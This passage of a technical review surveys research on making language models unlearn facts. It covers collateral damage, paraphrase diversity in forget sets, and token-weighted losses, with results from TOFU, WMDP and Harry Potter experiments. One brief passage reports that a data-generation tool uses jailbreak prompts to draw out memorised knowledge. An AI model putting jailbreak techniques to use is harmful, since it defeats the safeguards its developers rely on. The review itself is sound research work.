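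For popular facts, the evidence on collateral damage is weaker than it appears. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) sorted 11,600 questions by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on all of them and then removed either the most or the least popular tenth. The scores below measure overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

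| Gradient ascent on | Score on forgotten facts | Score on retained facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | 0.633 | 0.867 |
| Popular facts | 0.191 | 0.409 |

Removing popular facts did far more damage, but it also removed much more of the target, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen at equal forgetting. Another run in the same paper suggests that the gap could disappear. With a lower learning rate and a larger forget set, gradient ascent reduced the score on popular facts to 0.499 and left the score on retained facts at 0.842. That is more forgetting than in the run on rare facts, with nearly the same damage.

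Borisiuk and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 7B and present the results as confirmation. The results do confirm that popular facts are hard to remove, since gradient ascent lowered their score only from 0.91 to 0.85. But the score on retained facts did not fall in that run, whereas removing rare facts lowered it from 0.50 to 0.40. Only RMU did more damage when the target facts were popular. Popularity clearly affects how aggressively a developer must train a model to forget, and more aggressive training causes damage. It is still unknown whether forgetting popular facts does more damage than forgetting rare facts to the same degree. The effect of rewording the facts is also unknown, because the questions stayed the same throughout.

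### Predicting damage before unlearning

If damage depends on the relation between the forget set and the model's other knowledge, developers should be able to estimate it in advance. Su and colleagues tried this with the 100 forget sets they had made from Wikipedia passages. They described each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set with 80 features, such as the length and vocabulary of the texts and the distance between their average *embeddings* (vectors that a separate model computes to represent meaning). They then trained three standard statistical models to predict the collateral damage ratio without using the unlearned models or their gradients.

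To test the predictions, the researchers held back all forget sets from one subject area at a time. The best predictor explained 53% to 87% of the variation in damage, depending on the language model and unlearning method. On a tenth subject area not used in training, the best predictor explained 58% to 89%. But a developer wouldn't know in advance which predictor to choose, and a poor choice explained as little as 26%.

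Distance between the average embeddings was the strongest single feature, with damage spreading less between sets that were further apart. For gradient ascent and NPO, distance alone ranked the pairs clearly less well than the full set of features, but for the third method it ranked them equally well. The reported rank correlations, at most 0.6 in this test, are lower than the share of explained variation would suggest, so the comparison between distance alone and the full set is more informative than the correlation values themselves.

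The explained part can't be credited to prior knowledge alone, because the other useful features include the texts' relative lengths and variety of vocabulary, which are properties of wording, and embeddings respond to phrasing as well as subject. The unexplained part can't all be credited to wording either, because it includes noise and everything the features fail to measure. Su and colleagues also varied wording very little. All their passages come from Wikipedia, which has a fairly uniform style, and no two forget sets express the same facts in different words. A predictor trained on such data can help a developer identify subjects that are risky to remove, but it wasn't trained to predict what would happen if the developer kept the facts and rewrote the sentences.

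## Whether paraphrase diversity makes forgetting more precise or merely broader

A developer can reword a forget set without changing its facts by replacing each sentence with another that means the same, or by stating each fact several times in different words. The second method raises paraphrase diversity, which could plausibly make forgetting either more precise or broader. When the wording varies, the examples share only the fact, so training may concentrate on it. But each new phrasing also gives the model more text to suppress, which may damage other knowledge that people express in the same ways.

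A small extension of the linear model from the previous section shows how both could be true. Represent each example as the sum of one vector for its fact, $u$, and another for its wording, $t$, and suppose that all these vectors have length 1 and do not overlap. Ten updates on a single wording move the weights along

$$10u + 10t,$$

while one update on each of ten wordings moves them along

$$10u + t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_{10}.$$

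Training on one wording or on ten pushes equally hard against the fact to be forgotten. With one wording, the model's output on a retained question that shares the wording but concerns another fact shifts by 10, in arbitrary units, for a squared error of 100. With ten wordings, the output on a retained question in any one of them shifts by 1, for a squared error of 1. The largest squared error is a hundred times smaller with ten wordings, but it affects ten kinds of question instead of one.

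But real paraphrases overlap. Ten ways of asking where an author was born all mention births, writers and places, so training's effect on these shared elements accumulates along with its effect on the fact. Varied wording could then shift the damage from questions with the same form to questions on the same topic. Only experiments can show how large each effect is.

### Rewording the questions about ten authors

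The best evidence for precision comes from *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. The researchers took a Llama 2 chat model that had learned all of TOFU and had it unlearn ten of the invented authors. They focused on questions that ask for an author's full name, nearly all of which follow one pattern. They measured the similarity of two questions with Chang and Lee's formula, but left names and dates in place. The formula takes the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one question into the other, divides it by the length of the longer question, and subtracts the result from one.

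For example, "Who wrote Emma?" has 15 characters and becomes "Who wrote Dune?" with four substitutions, so the similarity is $1 - 4/15 = 0.73$. Turning it into "Emma is by whom?", which has 16 characters, takes 13 edits, so the similarity is 0.19. Because the formula compares characters rather than meaning, the two questions about different books score as more similar than the two with the same answer.

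GPT-4o wrote several paraphrases of each name question. The researchers discarded any that changed the meaning, added information, or differed from another paraphrase by little more than word order. One original question asked for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. Its replacement mentions that someone born there on that date became a known author, and asks whether the model knows who it was. The answers did not change.

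Rewording lowered the forget questions' average similarity to a comparison set from 0.4513 to 0.2241. The comparison set asked for other authors' names in the usual form. Meaningless Latin filler scores about 0.18 against the forget sets of three other benchmarks, so the rewording must have removed most of the common pattern.

The paper then asks which part of an answer the model forgets. It divides the average loss on template tokens by the average loss on keyword tokens:

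$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}}.$$

In the answer about the author from Kuwait City, the keywords are his name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and the template is the sentence that leads up to it. Suppose unlearning raises the average loss to 6 on the template and to 2 on the name. The ratio of template loss to keyword loss is then 3, and the model has mostly unlearned how to begin the sentence. This ratio kept rising during unlearning with the original questions but settled at about 1 with the reworded ones.

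A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the name is gone, because both losses could be equally low. A more direct test gives the model the beginning of the answer and has it complete the rest. After unlearning on the original questions, the model still produced the right name about 90% of the time, even once it had stopped producing such answers without that help. After unlearning on the reworded questions, it did so 30% of the time at step 25 and never at later steps. There were only about ten names to recover, so each one moves the rate by about ten points, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

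Surprisingly, this worked even though the answers kept their boilerplate. The researchers' explanation is that fixed question and answer forms reinforce each other, so varying either one is enough. Training on the reworded set also made the model much less likely to recover the names when the researchers later fine-tuned it on harmless data.

Rewording also reduced the collateral damage. The scores below average three measures, where higher is better.

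| Questions about | Original forget questions | Reworded forget questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retained invented authors | 0.1607 | 0.3128 |
| Real authors | 0.4014 | 0.4852 |
| World facts | 0.6056 | 0.6104 |

The gain was largest for questions about the retained invented authors, which resemble the forgotten ones in both topic and form, while results on world facts barely changed. This suggests that variety did not just shift the damage from one kind of neighbour to another, since answers about the retained authors would then have got worse. Knowledge of these authors was still badly damaged, however, with the average probability of a correct answer rising only from 0.004 to 0.06.

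The researchers attribute the improvement to speed, since the model forgot the names in fewer unlearning steps when the questions varied. This helps a developer who stops training once the model has forgotten the target. But it leaves open whether each step did less harm or there were just fewer steps.

It is also unclear which property of the wording was responsible. In the paper's examples of the new set, each author appears once, in a question whose form no other author shares. This mainly removes boilerplate from the dataset, which could help even if every fact appeared in only one wording. TOFU's name questions are also extremely repetitive, so developers with less repetitive data should expect a smaller benefit.

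### Textbooks with fewer steps

Zhu and colleagues increased variety in a different way, by generating an entire forget set from the name of a subject. Their generator, GPT-4o-mini, works in three steps:

1. It divides the subject into ten subdomains.
2. For each subdomain, it lists 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, which makes 800 in all.
3. It writes five textbook chapters per bullet point, or 4,000 chapters.

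The researchers split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

They measured variety with *Self-BLEU*. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in reference texts. For example, two of the four two-word sequences in "Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction" also occur in "Carmen Montenegro writes horror fiction". Self-BLEU scores each text in a dataset against the others and averages the results, so a high value means the texts share much of their wording.

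The ablation removed the bullet points, then the audience levels, then the subdomains. The utility score weights forgetting and general ability equally, so a model that loses 60% of its score on the target and 4% of its general ability gets 28. The figures are averages over two models and three unlearning methods.

| Generator | Biosecurity: Self-BLEU | Biosecurity: utility | Cybersecurity: Self-BLEU | Cybersecurity: utility | Harry Potter: Self-BLEU | Harry Potter: utility |
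|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.758 | 17.83 | 0.811 | 17.33 | 0.778 | 28.05 |
| No bullet points | 0.880 | 13.50 | 0.880 | 17.38 | – | – |
| No bullet points or levels | 0.899 | 12.71 | 0.903 | 17.80 | – | – |
| None of the three | 0.930 | 14.17 | 0.930 | 16.93 | 0.913 | 21.67 |

Zhu and colleagues cautiously conclude that diversity may help. The Harry Potter results are the most encouraging, because the full generator often improved both forgetting and the preservation of general ability. With RMU on Llama 3, training on the full textbook lowered accuracy on questions about the novels to 26% and general ability by 2.4%, compared with 37% and 7.9% for the simplest version. With RMU on Mistral, the two sets performed almost identically.

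In cybersecurity, Self-BLEU rose about 70% as much as in biosecurity, yet utility hardly changed. In biosecurity, the most repetitive set did better than the two sets with intermediate levels of repetition. These results would be hard to explain if variety of wording were the cause.

The range of topics is a better candidate explanation. Without subdomains and bullet points, the generator has only a word such as "biosecurity" to work from. It could write about a few familiar subjects thousands of times and never reach others that the test covers. Removing the steps therefore makes the sentences more alike and also leaves facts out. In biosecurity, the whole decline appeared when the researchers removed the bullet points, which supply specific content. In cybersecurity, a few obvious topics may happen to cover more of the test. To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers would have had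 to keep the 800 bullet points and ask for more or less varied chapters about each.

The tests in this ablation are also too unrelated to the forgotten text to establish whether forgetting became broader. They cover exam questions, mathematics and trivia, so damage to knowledge of other fantasy novels would barely affect the scores.

The paper also reports scores for one subject that borders on the target, ordinary computer security. Zhu and colleagues compared the cybersecurity textbook with a simpler set, made by asking GPT-4o-mini to list key facts about cybersecurity. With representation rerouting, a method that works on activations, both sets lowered Mistral's score on hazardous questions to about 24 or 25%. But its score on computer security, originally 66%, fell to 34% with the textbook and only to 52% with the list. On Llama 3, the textbook did slightly better than the list on both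 measures, and with RMU on Mistral the two sets hardly differed. Wide coverage can therefore make a model lose neighbouring knowledge, but it doesn't always.

### Paraphrases written by the model itself

A forget set can only remove facts that the model has learned, but an outside generator may write about facts it hasn't. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore had the target model write its own forget set, using a tool they call BiForget. To remove individual facts, the tool restates each one with a different perspective, structure or style. To remove a whole subject, it generates texts around a list of topics, then uses jailbreak prompts and a test for memorised text to draw out what ordinary prompts miss.

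For individual facts, the researchers used the smallest TOFU task, which removes 1% of the data. Adding paraphrases to the original questions and answers produced these results on a Llama 3.1 model:

| Method | Forget quality: original | Forget quality: with paraphrases | Model utility: original | Model utility: with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
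| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| OBLIVIATE | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Gradient difference is gradient ascent with an added retain loss, and OBLIVIATE is another recent unlearning method. Forget quality is a p-value, so the step from 0.77 to 0.79 means nothing. The change for the first two methods is more informative, because the paraphrases moved them from below the usual threshold of 0.05 to above it. Utility fell by at most 0.02, so forgetting improved with almost no loss of other knowledge. However, the paraphrases did not protect that knowledge, whereas in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* they seemed to. The paraphrases were added to the original examples, which made the forget set larger, so some of the better forgetting may come from the additional data.

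The results for whole subjects depend on the unlearning method. With RMU, BiForget's more varied data looked more precise than the textbook data of Zhu and colleagues, because it lowered biosecurity accuracy further (to 26.5%, against 33.0%) and left the MMLU score higher (62.7%, against 45.0%). With ELM, BiForget's data looked merely more powerful, because it lowered biosecurity accuracy much further (to 29.3%, against 60.2%) but left MMLU slightly lower (57.3%, against 60.1%).

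In the Harry Potter experiments, gradient ascent with a retain term scored 20.7 on retained knowledge with BiForget's data and 9.2 with the textbook, at about the same level of forgetting. Both scores are far below the 74.5 of a model that never trained on the target books. BiForget's set was a fifth as long, so if each model made the same number of passes over its data, the one trained on BiForget's set had fewer updates that could damage retained knowledge.

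Xu and colleagues measured diversity by how far apart the texts lie in an embedding space, and this changes which datasets count as varied. On biosecurity, web text that GPT-4o-mini had filtered by subject scores 0.34 on their measure and the textbook 0.15. Yet in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the textbook gave better utility than the filtered text in ten of twelve comparisons. Texts spread apart by irrelevant content are not useful for unlearning, and a developer who tries to maximise a diversity score could end up with a dataset of them.

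### Forgetting that follows the form of the question

The clearest argument for varied forget sets is that models trained on uniform ones forget too narrowly. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) had models unlearn facts about 200 famous people, then tested the same kind of knowledge in four formats. The last format requires the model to spell out the answer letter by letter, so it can't use the tokens it was trained on. The table shows how much the average probability of the correct answer fell in a Llama 3 model. "Refusal" means training the model on questions paired with responses such as "I don't know", while gradient ascent used ordinary prose about the people.

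| Test format | Refusal: target people | Refusal: retained knowledge | Gradient ascent: target people | Gradient ascent: retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 58% | 48% | 42% | 8% |
| Fill in the blank | 34% | 29% | 49% | 21% |
| Multiple choice | 6% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Spelled-out answer | 19% | 14% | 15% | 4% |

Refusal training carried over from the target people to knowledge the model should have kept, but barely carried over from direct questions to multiple choice. The model seems to have learned to avoid answering direct questions, whoever they were about. Gradient ascent was more selective on direct questions, but it also left most of the targeted knowledge accessible in unfamiliar formats. The pattern was less clear in a Mistral model, where refusal training lowered fill-in-the-blank performance more for knowledge the model should have kept than for the targets.

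Training on several formats should make the model forget more consistently. It could also extend the damage to retained knowledge in each new format, since forgetting and damage occurred together in the refusal results. Ye and colleagues didn't test this, because no forget set in their comparison mixed formats. They instead recommend editing the model's weights directly so that it treats one person as another.

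Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, did vary the format, and they varied the retain set with it. They argue that forgetting should generalise over every way of asking for a fact, but to no other fact. Their training data on the Challenger disaster cover 25 facts, with questions in both directions (from the event to the detail, and from the detail to the event). Each question appears in ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. The retain set includes three kinds of close neighbour:

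- questions of the same form about something else, such as Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres;
- questions that use the topic's words in another sense, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep;
- questions about related subjects, such as other shuttles and missions.

The retain questions are also reworded, so that style alone doesn't separate them from the forget questions.

Results from models trained on an older dataset show why such neighbours are needed. Gradient difference with that data cut a small Llama model's score from 36% to 6% on same-form questions, and from 70% to 42% on questions that share the topic's words. When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", models trained with most of the methods gave a wrong or garbled answer.

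With the new training data, gradient difference left 4% of the facts recoverable by at least one test question, compared with 16% before. Accuracy on retained questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, close to the original model's 51.1%. With NPO, the share of recoverable facts fell from 96% to 12%, while retained accuracy went from 40.8% to 39.8%. RMU left every fact recoverable with either dataset. For most methods, the new data made forgetting much broader across phrasings without a comparable loss of other facts.

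But Peleg and colleagues changed the direction of the questions, the number of versions and the retain set together, so we can't credit the improvement to paraphrases alone. If the retain set did most to protect neighbouring facts and the varied questions did most to remove the target, the two methods may have differed because NPO benefited mainly from the varied questions, while gradient difference benefited from both changes. Only a run with the old retain questions and the new forget questions could confirm this.

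### Why rewriting can look harmless

*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewriting the forget set made almost no difference to unlearning. The researchers replaced each text with the model's own rewrite, which was meant to be clearer and more concise without changing the meaning. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, RMU lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 32.3% with the original texts and to 31.4% with the rewritten ones. MMLU scores after unlearning were 56.9% with the originals and 56.8% with the rewrites. When one of the two unlearned models got a question wrong, the other did too more than 93% of the time.

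To explain this, Wang and colleagues had a language model mark the words that matter most for biosecurity. Rewriting preserved 94.5% of them. Unlearning on the marked words alone worked about as well as unlearning on the full texts, and randomly masking up to 30% of the tokens did little harm. They infer that unlearning depends on meaning rather than surface patterns, which appears to contradict *Rethinking Benign Relearning*.

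The two results mostly don't contradict each other, because the interventions were different. Wang and colleagues replaced each text with a single paraphrase. This changed the wording without adding variety, and it could even have made the set more uniform, since one model rewrote everything in the same style. The other study varied the form of questions that had nearly all shared one. In the linear model above, replacing $t$ with another vector of the same length changes which retained questions are harmed, but not how much.

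There was also less to gain from paraphrasing the WMDP texts, which are excerpts from scientific articles. These excerpts don't share a sentence pattern, so boilerplate was probably never a large part of what the model learned from them. TOFU's name questions, by contrast, repeat almost every word except the author's details.

The tests also differ. The reworded TOFU questions helped most on retained questions that resembled the forget set, and hardly at all on world facts. MMLU is closer to the world facts, so Wang and colleagues would probably have missed such a benefit even if it existed. RMU also works differently from losses that act on the probability of each answer, so results for one may not hold for the other.

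In their other experiment, which used NPO to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books, the score for retained knowledge fell from 66.9 to 57.2 with the original text and to 50.7 with the rewritten text. Wang and colleagues describe the loss of utility as minimal, but it was two thirds larger with the rewritten text. The score stayed above 56 with two other rewritten versions, which carried a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words). Rewriting alone therefore can't explain the lower score, but chance might.

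### When the request covers more than one text

A forget set can be enlarged with paraphrases or by collecting more of the texts from which the model could have learned the target. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) study how to collect these texts, using CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. A request names 50 works that the model should stop reproducing word for word, and a *curator*, which can be a search program, picks the passages for the forget set. The model should still be able to reproduce other works and answer factual questions about all the works.

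The text of a popular song is hard to isolate in a training corpus. In one corpus, five-word sequences from at least 147 documents cover 94% of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Some of the song's lines appear in a file of Python code and in a sandwich review. A narrow search misses most of these documents, and a wide one also returns programming material and restaurant reviews.

Jha and colleagues counted the passages that a model could continue word for word with a probability of at least 0.1%. With a forget set chosen by standard keyword search from a large training corpus, unlearning reduced this number by an average of 21.4% for the works it was meant to remove and by slightly more, 23.4%, for other works. In one Llama model, the reduction was 28.9% for the requested works and 51.2% for the others. Performance on factual questions about the works fell by only 1.1 percentage points on average,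 so unlearning reduced recitation but left most factual knowledge intact.

In these experiments, strong suppression always came with substantial damage to other works. Irrelevant text from the search cannot fully explain this damage, because it also occurred when the forget set contained only the target. As a stress test, the researchers gave the unlearning method exactly the passages on which they would later test the model. This almost eliminated recitation of the requested works, but it also suppressed many others, and some models lost general abilities.

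Precision may also mean something different for song lyrics than for facts. A paraphrase of a fact still contains what the model should forget, but a paraphrase of a lyric doesn't, because the target is the wording itself. Jha and colleagues didn't vary the number of paraphrases, so their results give reason to worry about broad suppression but don't test the effect of paraphrase diversity.

Adding related facts to a forget set can also make a model lose other knowledge. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compares forget sets that contain only the target facts with sets that also contain facts from which a model could infer them. Each set had 236 examples, and each model trained for five epochs. Including the supporting facts improved forgetting under all five methods, but it also lowered the score for other local knowledge every time. With gradient ascent, for example, the forgetting score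 rose from 0.871 to 0.926 and the local knowledge score fell from 0.857 to 0.745. Since the sets were the same size, the loss must come from what the examples contained.

Developers often can't tell how well their forget set matches what the model knows. *Confess What You Know* (2026) calls this gap forget-set misalignment, which includes requests that are too broad. A paraphrase that adds a new detail has the same problem on a small scale. It may make the model forget a fact that nobody wanted to remove, and researchers would then mistake the effects of varied content for those of varied wording.

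### Fixed facts and a varying number of paraphrases

None of these studies changed only the number of paraphrases. An experiment that did would first teach every model invented facts, as in TOFU, from the same number of descriptions, because the wording of those descriptions also affects how easily a fact can be removed. During unlearning, each fact would appear 16 times, in one, two, four, eight or 16 wordings depending on the condition, with each wording repeated equally often. Example length, the retain set, the learning rate and the number of updates would stay fixed. People would check that each paraphrase states the same fact and nothing else.

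The condition with one wording per fact would need two versions, one where all facts share a sentence pattern and one where each fact has its own. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* may have measured mainly the difference between these two versions. Any further improvement from using 16 wordings per fact would be due to paraphrase diversity itself.

The experiment would test forgetting with wordings that none of the models had seen. It would measure collateral damage with questions the models should still be able to answer: questions in the same forms about other people, questions about other facts concerning the same people, and questions about unrelated subjects. If variety makes forgetting more precise, damage on the same-form questions should shrink as the number of wordings grows, and damage on other facts about the same people should not increase. If variety only makes forgetting broader,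 models trained on more wordings should lose more of those other facts, even when compared with models that have forgotten the target equally well.

Varied examples may work faster, so the researchers would have to save each model at regular intervals during training. Comparing saved models that have forgotten the same amount would show a developer which dataset does less damage. Comparing them after the same number of updates would show whether varied wording makes each update less harmful or only allows training to stop sooner. Repeating the experiment with a retain set that contains the same question forms would also be useful, since that might prevent most of the damage without any paraphrases.

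## Whether long or mixed-content examples spread the damage

Besides paraphrasing the words around a fact, a developer decides how many of them to include and whether they state other facts. Suppose an answer in a forget set has 40 tokens, 5 of which carry the fact. If the forget loss weights all tokens equally, 35 of its 40 terms, or 87.5%, apply to the other tokens. In a 10-token answer where the same 5 tokens carry the fact, the share is 50%.

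For the same pressure on the fact, the long answer therefore puts seven times as much pressure on other words as the short one (35 terms against 5). Averaging the loss over each answer, as Maini and colleagues do, doesn't change this ratio. With averaging, the fact gets an eighth of each update in the long answer, compared with half in the short one, so training on the long answer takes about four times as long to push the fact equally hard.

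The loss usually covers only the answer, so a developer can move background into the question without adding terms to the loss. When the forget set is made up of articles or book chapters, the loss covers every word.

### From loss terms to damage

Ordinary words can supply a smaller share of the gradient than of the loss terms. Under gradient ascent, the push on a token's own score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If each of the 35 ordinary words has probability 0.99 and each of the 5 fact-bearing tokens has probability 0.9, the pushes add up to 0.35 for the ordinary words and 0.5 for the fact-bearing tokens, so the ordinary words supply only 41% of the total. As training drives every probability towards zero, each push approaches 1 and the ordinary words' share rises towards 87.5%, which is their share of the loss terms.

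A word's share of the gradient doesn't determine its share of the damage either, because updates from different words can cancel out, and they do harm only where they overlap with something the model should keep. The retain loss can also repair much of what the forget loss does to a word like "the", because that word appears throughout the retain set.

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* shows that a model can forget words that have no share of the loss. In one experiment, ChatGPT-4 separated the unwanted words in each TOFU answer, such as the city where an author was born, from the general ones. The researchers then applied NPO to the unwanted words alone. The model forgot the general words anyway, and its utility fell by 74%, compared with about 86% under ordinary NPO, which covers every word.

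The paper's explanation is that a model can make a word less probable by raising the scores of all other words, which distorts its predictions in general. Adding a loss that protects the general words slowed the decline in utility, and replacing NPO with a loss that lowers the unwanted words' own scores slowed it further. Much of the damage in this experiment therefore came from how the loss suppressed the fact itself, and a shorter answer would not have prevented it.

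### Giving each token its own weight

Researchers can also change the loss share without rewriting the text, by giving each token $x_t$ of a forget example $x$ a weight $z_{x,t}$ between 0 and 1:

$$\sum_{x\in D_r}\sum_{t}\ell_r(x_t\mid x_{<t};\theta)\;+\;\sum_{x\in D_f}\sum_{t} z_{x,t}\,\ell_f(x_t\mid x_{<t};\theta).$$

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary loss. If the weight is 1 for the five fact-bearing tokens and 0 for the rest, the 40-token answer and the 10-token answer contribute five terms each. If the extra terms cause the harm from long examples, good weights should therefore remove most of it. Weighting differs slightly from shortening, though, because the words before the fact still influence how the model predicts it.

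The difficulty is knowing which tokens carry the fact. Researchers have tried at least five ways to find out:

- A language model can label the unwanted words, as ChatGPT-4 did above. For long texts, the same researchers hid one word at a time from a small model called DistilBERT and treated the word as general if the model guessed it.
- Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, compare two assistant models, one trained on all the data and the other, for example, on the retain set alone. If their probabilities for a token differ by more than a threshold, the token probably depends on the forget set.
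- Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use the entropy $H_i$ of the model's prediction at each position. In an answer of $n$ tokens, token $i$ gets the weight $nH_i/\sum_j H_j$. The model usually has little doubt about where "the" belongs but can think of many possible names.
- Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, mask the nouns in each question and measure how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. They combine this attribution score with entropy, in a ratio of 70 to 30, and by default train on the top 20% of tokens.
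- Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, derive the weights from conflict with the retain loss.

For the last method, let $R(\theta)$ be the total retain loss, $R^*$ its lowest possible value, $\ell_f^i$ the forget loss on token $i$, and $\ell_f^{\min}$ the lowest value a forget loss can take. The conflict for token $i$ is

$$\kappa_i=\min_\theta\big[R(\theta)-R^*+\ell_f^i(\theta)-\ell_f^{\min}\big].$$

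$\kappa_i$ is zero if some version of the model suppresses the token completely and still does as well as possible on the retain set. It should be close to zero for an invented author's name, but not for a function word in an ordinary phrase, because retained sentences use the same phrase. Computing $\kappa_i$ would require a separate optimisation for every token, so the researchers train a simple scorer on the model's activations, alternating between updates to the scorer and the model. They prove that the ideal version of this joint problem finds the right tokens, assuming that the two groups separate cleanly and that the developer knows what share of tokens to select. They accept that natural language may fit the assumption only approximately.

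Yüce and colleagues tested several ways of weighting tokens against labelled answers from TOFU. They measured how often a randomly chosen fact-bearing token ranked above a randomly chosen other token in the same answer, so guessing gives 50%. Their own scorer ranked 75% of these pairs correctly. Entropy and a rule that picks out nouns reached 67 to 68%, and methods based on two assistant models reached 54 to 63%. Weights that grow with the model's confidence scored 33%, because the model is most confident about the ordinary words.

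A model predicts a thoroughly memorised fact with little uncertainty, so the tokens a developer most wants to remove can have low entropy. This is one reason Wu and Zhou use entropy only as a supplement.

### What perfect labels achieve

Yüce and colleagues also trained models with the labels themselves as weights, which is the clearest test of whether loss on ordinary words does harm. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to forget 10% of the authors in TOFU. Below, "forgetting" is the percentage drop in a judge's score on the forget set, in the worst case across paraphrased questions, and "damage" is the percentage drop on retained questions.

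| Token weights | Forget loss | Forgetting | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Saturated | 50.0 | 8.5 |
| Ground-truth labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 |
| Ground-truth labels | Saturated | 90.2 | 3.9 |
| Learned scorer | Gradient ascent | 31.0 | 3.8 |
| Learned scorer | Saturated | 61.9 | 3.4 |
| Learned scorer | Saturated, adjusted by score | 84.4 | 6.3 |

The saturated loss is $p^\beta\log p$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Its minimum is at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$, so it stops lowering a token's probability at that value, which is about 0.14 when $\beta=0.5$. In the last row, the token's score also changes the exponent, which weakens the updates for tokens with uncertain scores.

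With the saturated loss, switching from equal weights to ground-truth labels raised forgetting from 50.0 to 90.2 and cut the damage by more than half. The text was the same in both runs, so applying the loss to ordinary words seems harmful. The labels achieved much less with plain gradient ascent. The model forgot slightly less than it did with equal weights and the saturated loss, and the damage was nearly as great.

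The comparison has some weaknesses. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers tuned each method separately, so tuning may explain part of any difference. The equal-weights run uses an earlier method that Yüce and colleagues treat as equivalent to the saturated loss, so the match is close but perhaps not exact. A language model also produced the "ground truth".

In their main experiment, on a model with 8 billion parameters, RMU limited the damage without choosing tokens. After careful tuning, it reduced scores on retained questions by only 1.3%, compared with 3.5% for the learned scorer, although it also made the model forget somewhat less (87.2 against 95.2). RMU had a poor reputation on TOFU before such tuning, so some earlier comparisons probably overstate the benefits of choosing tokens.

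### Short answers and long documents

In most results, choosing which tokens count toward the loss helps less with long documents than with short ones. If loss on irrelevant words is a major cause of damage, we would expect the opposite, because long documents tend to contain more of those words.

Wu and Zhou saw large gains on TOFU's short answers. When they restricted gradient ascent to a fifth of the tokens, a Llama 2 model's score for reproducing retained answers rose from 0.42 to 0.63, and its score for the answers it should forget fell from 0.16 to 0.07. The gains were much smaller on the scientific passages of WMDP, where the same change lowered biosecurity accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and raised the MMLU score by 0.7. Other methods and a Qwen model showed larger gains on WMDP, but never more than about 5 points on MMLU.

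*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* reports a similar contrast. Its full method did well on TOFU but not on the Harry Potter books, where single forget examples run to about 175,000 words. With a retain loss, the model's score for retained knowledge fell from 69.4 to 40.2. With a rival method that treats all words alike, the score fell only to 52.7, and the model forgot a similar amount of the target material.

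The contrast doesn't rule out damage from length, because long documents also make the tokens harder to select. ChatGPT couldn't process a whole book, so DistilBERT selected the words instead. A scientific passage may also have no short span that contains the hazardous knowledge. MMLU can fail to detect damage to closely related subjects.

In other experiments, token weights improved forgetting more clearly than they reduced damage. When a small Llama model had to forget 10% of TOFU, the entropy weights of Koh and colleagues raised forget quality from 0.002 under gradient ascent to 0.32, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They reduced the loss of utility only from 4.3% to 3.5%. On WMDP, Koh and colleagues compared methods at a similar level of damage, with MMLU down from 45% to about 35%. Biosecurity accuracy was 36.5% with entropy weights and 39.8% with plain gradient ascent. A rule that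 selects named entities did as well as entropy on this test.

Wan and colleagues report better preservation overall, but the results in their table are mixed. The closest baseline to their method uses gradient ascent on all tokens, with the same training on retained data. Choosing tokens with a pair of large assistant models instead raised the score for retained TOFU authors from 0.39 to 0.48, but lowered the scores for real authors from 0.75 to 0.67 and for world facts from 0.73 to 0.57.

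Wu and Zhou offer a theoretical reason to expect more. They assume that the gradients of fact-bearing tokens point, on average, in directions that produce forgetting, and that the gradients of other tokens point in unrelated directions. If the other tokens supply most of the noise, selecting the fact-bearing tokens improves the ratio of useful signal to noise by a factor on the order of $T/|K|$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $|K|$ the number that carry the fact. This ratio is 8 for the 40-token answer and 2 for the 10-token answer. But the estimate assumes that ordinary words cause most of the problem, and the NPO experiment suggests that updates on the fact-bearing tokens do a lot of harm too.

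### Facts learned together in one passage

A passage can also mix a fact to be removed with facts the model should keep. Wu and colleagues studied this in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (first released in June 2025 and revised for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026). They varied the texts from which a model learned its facts, then tried to remove some of those facts with the same methods each time.

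Their main dataset has 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 invented people. Some models learned each fact from a single sentence, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", and others from three paraphrases. Others learned from paragraphs that each summarize all the facts about one person. The researchers also built a version of TOFU in which one long answer covers all twenty facts about an author.

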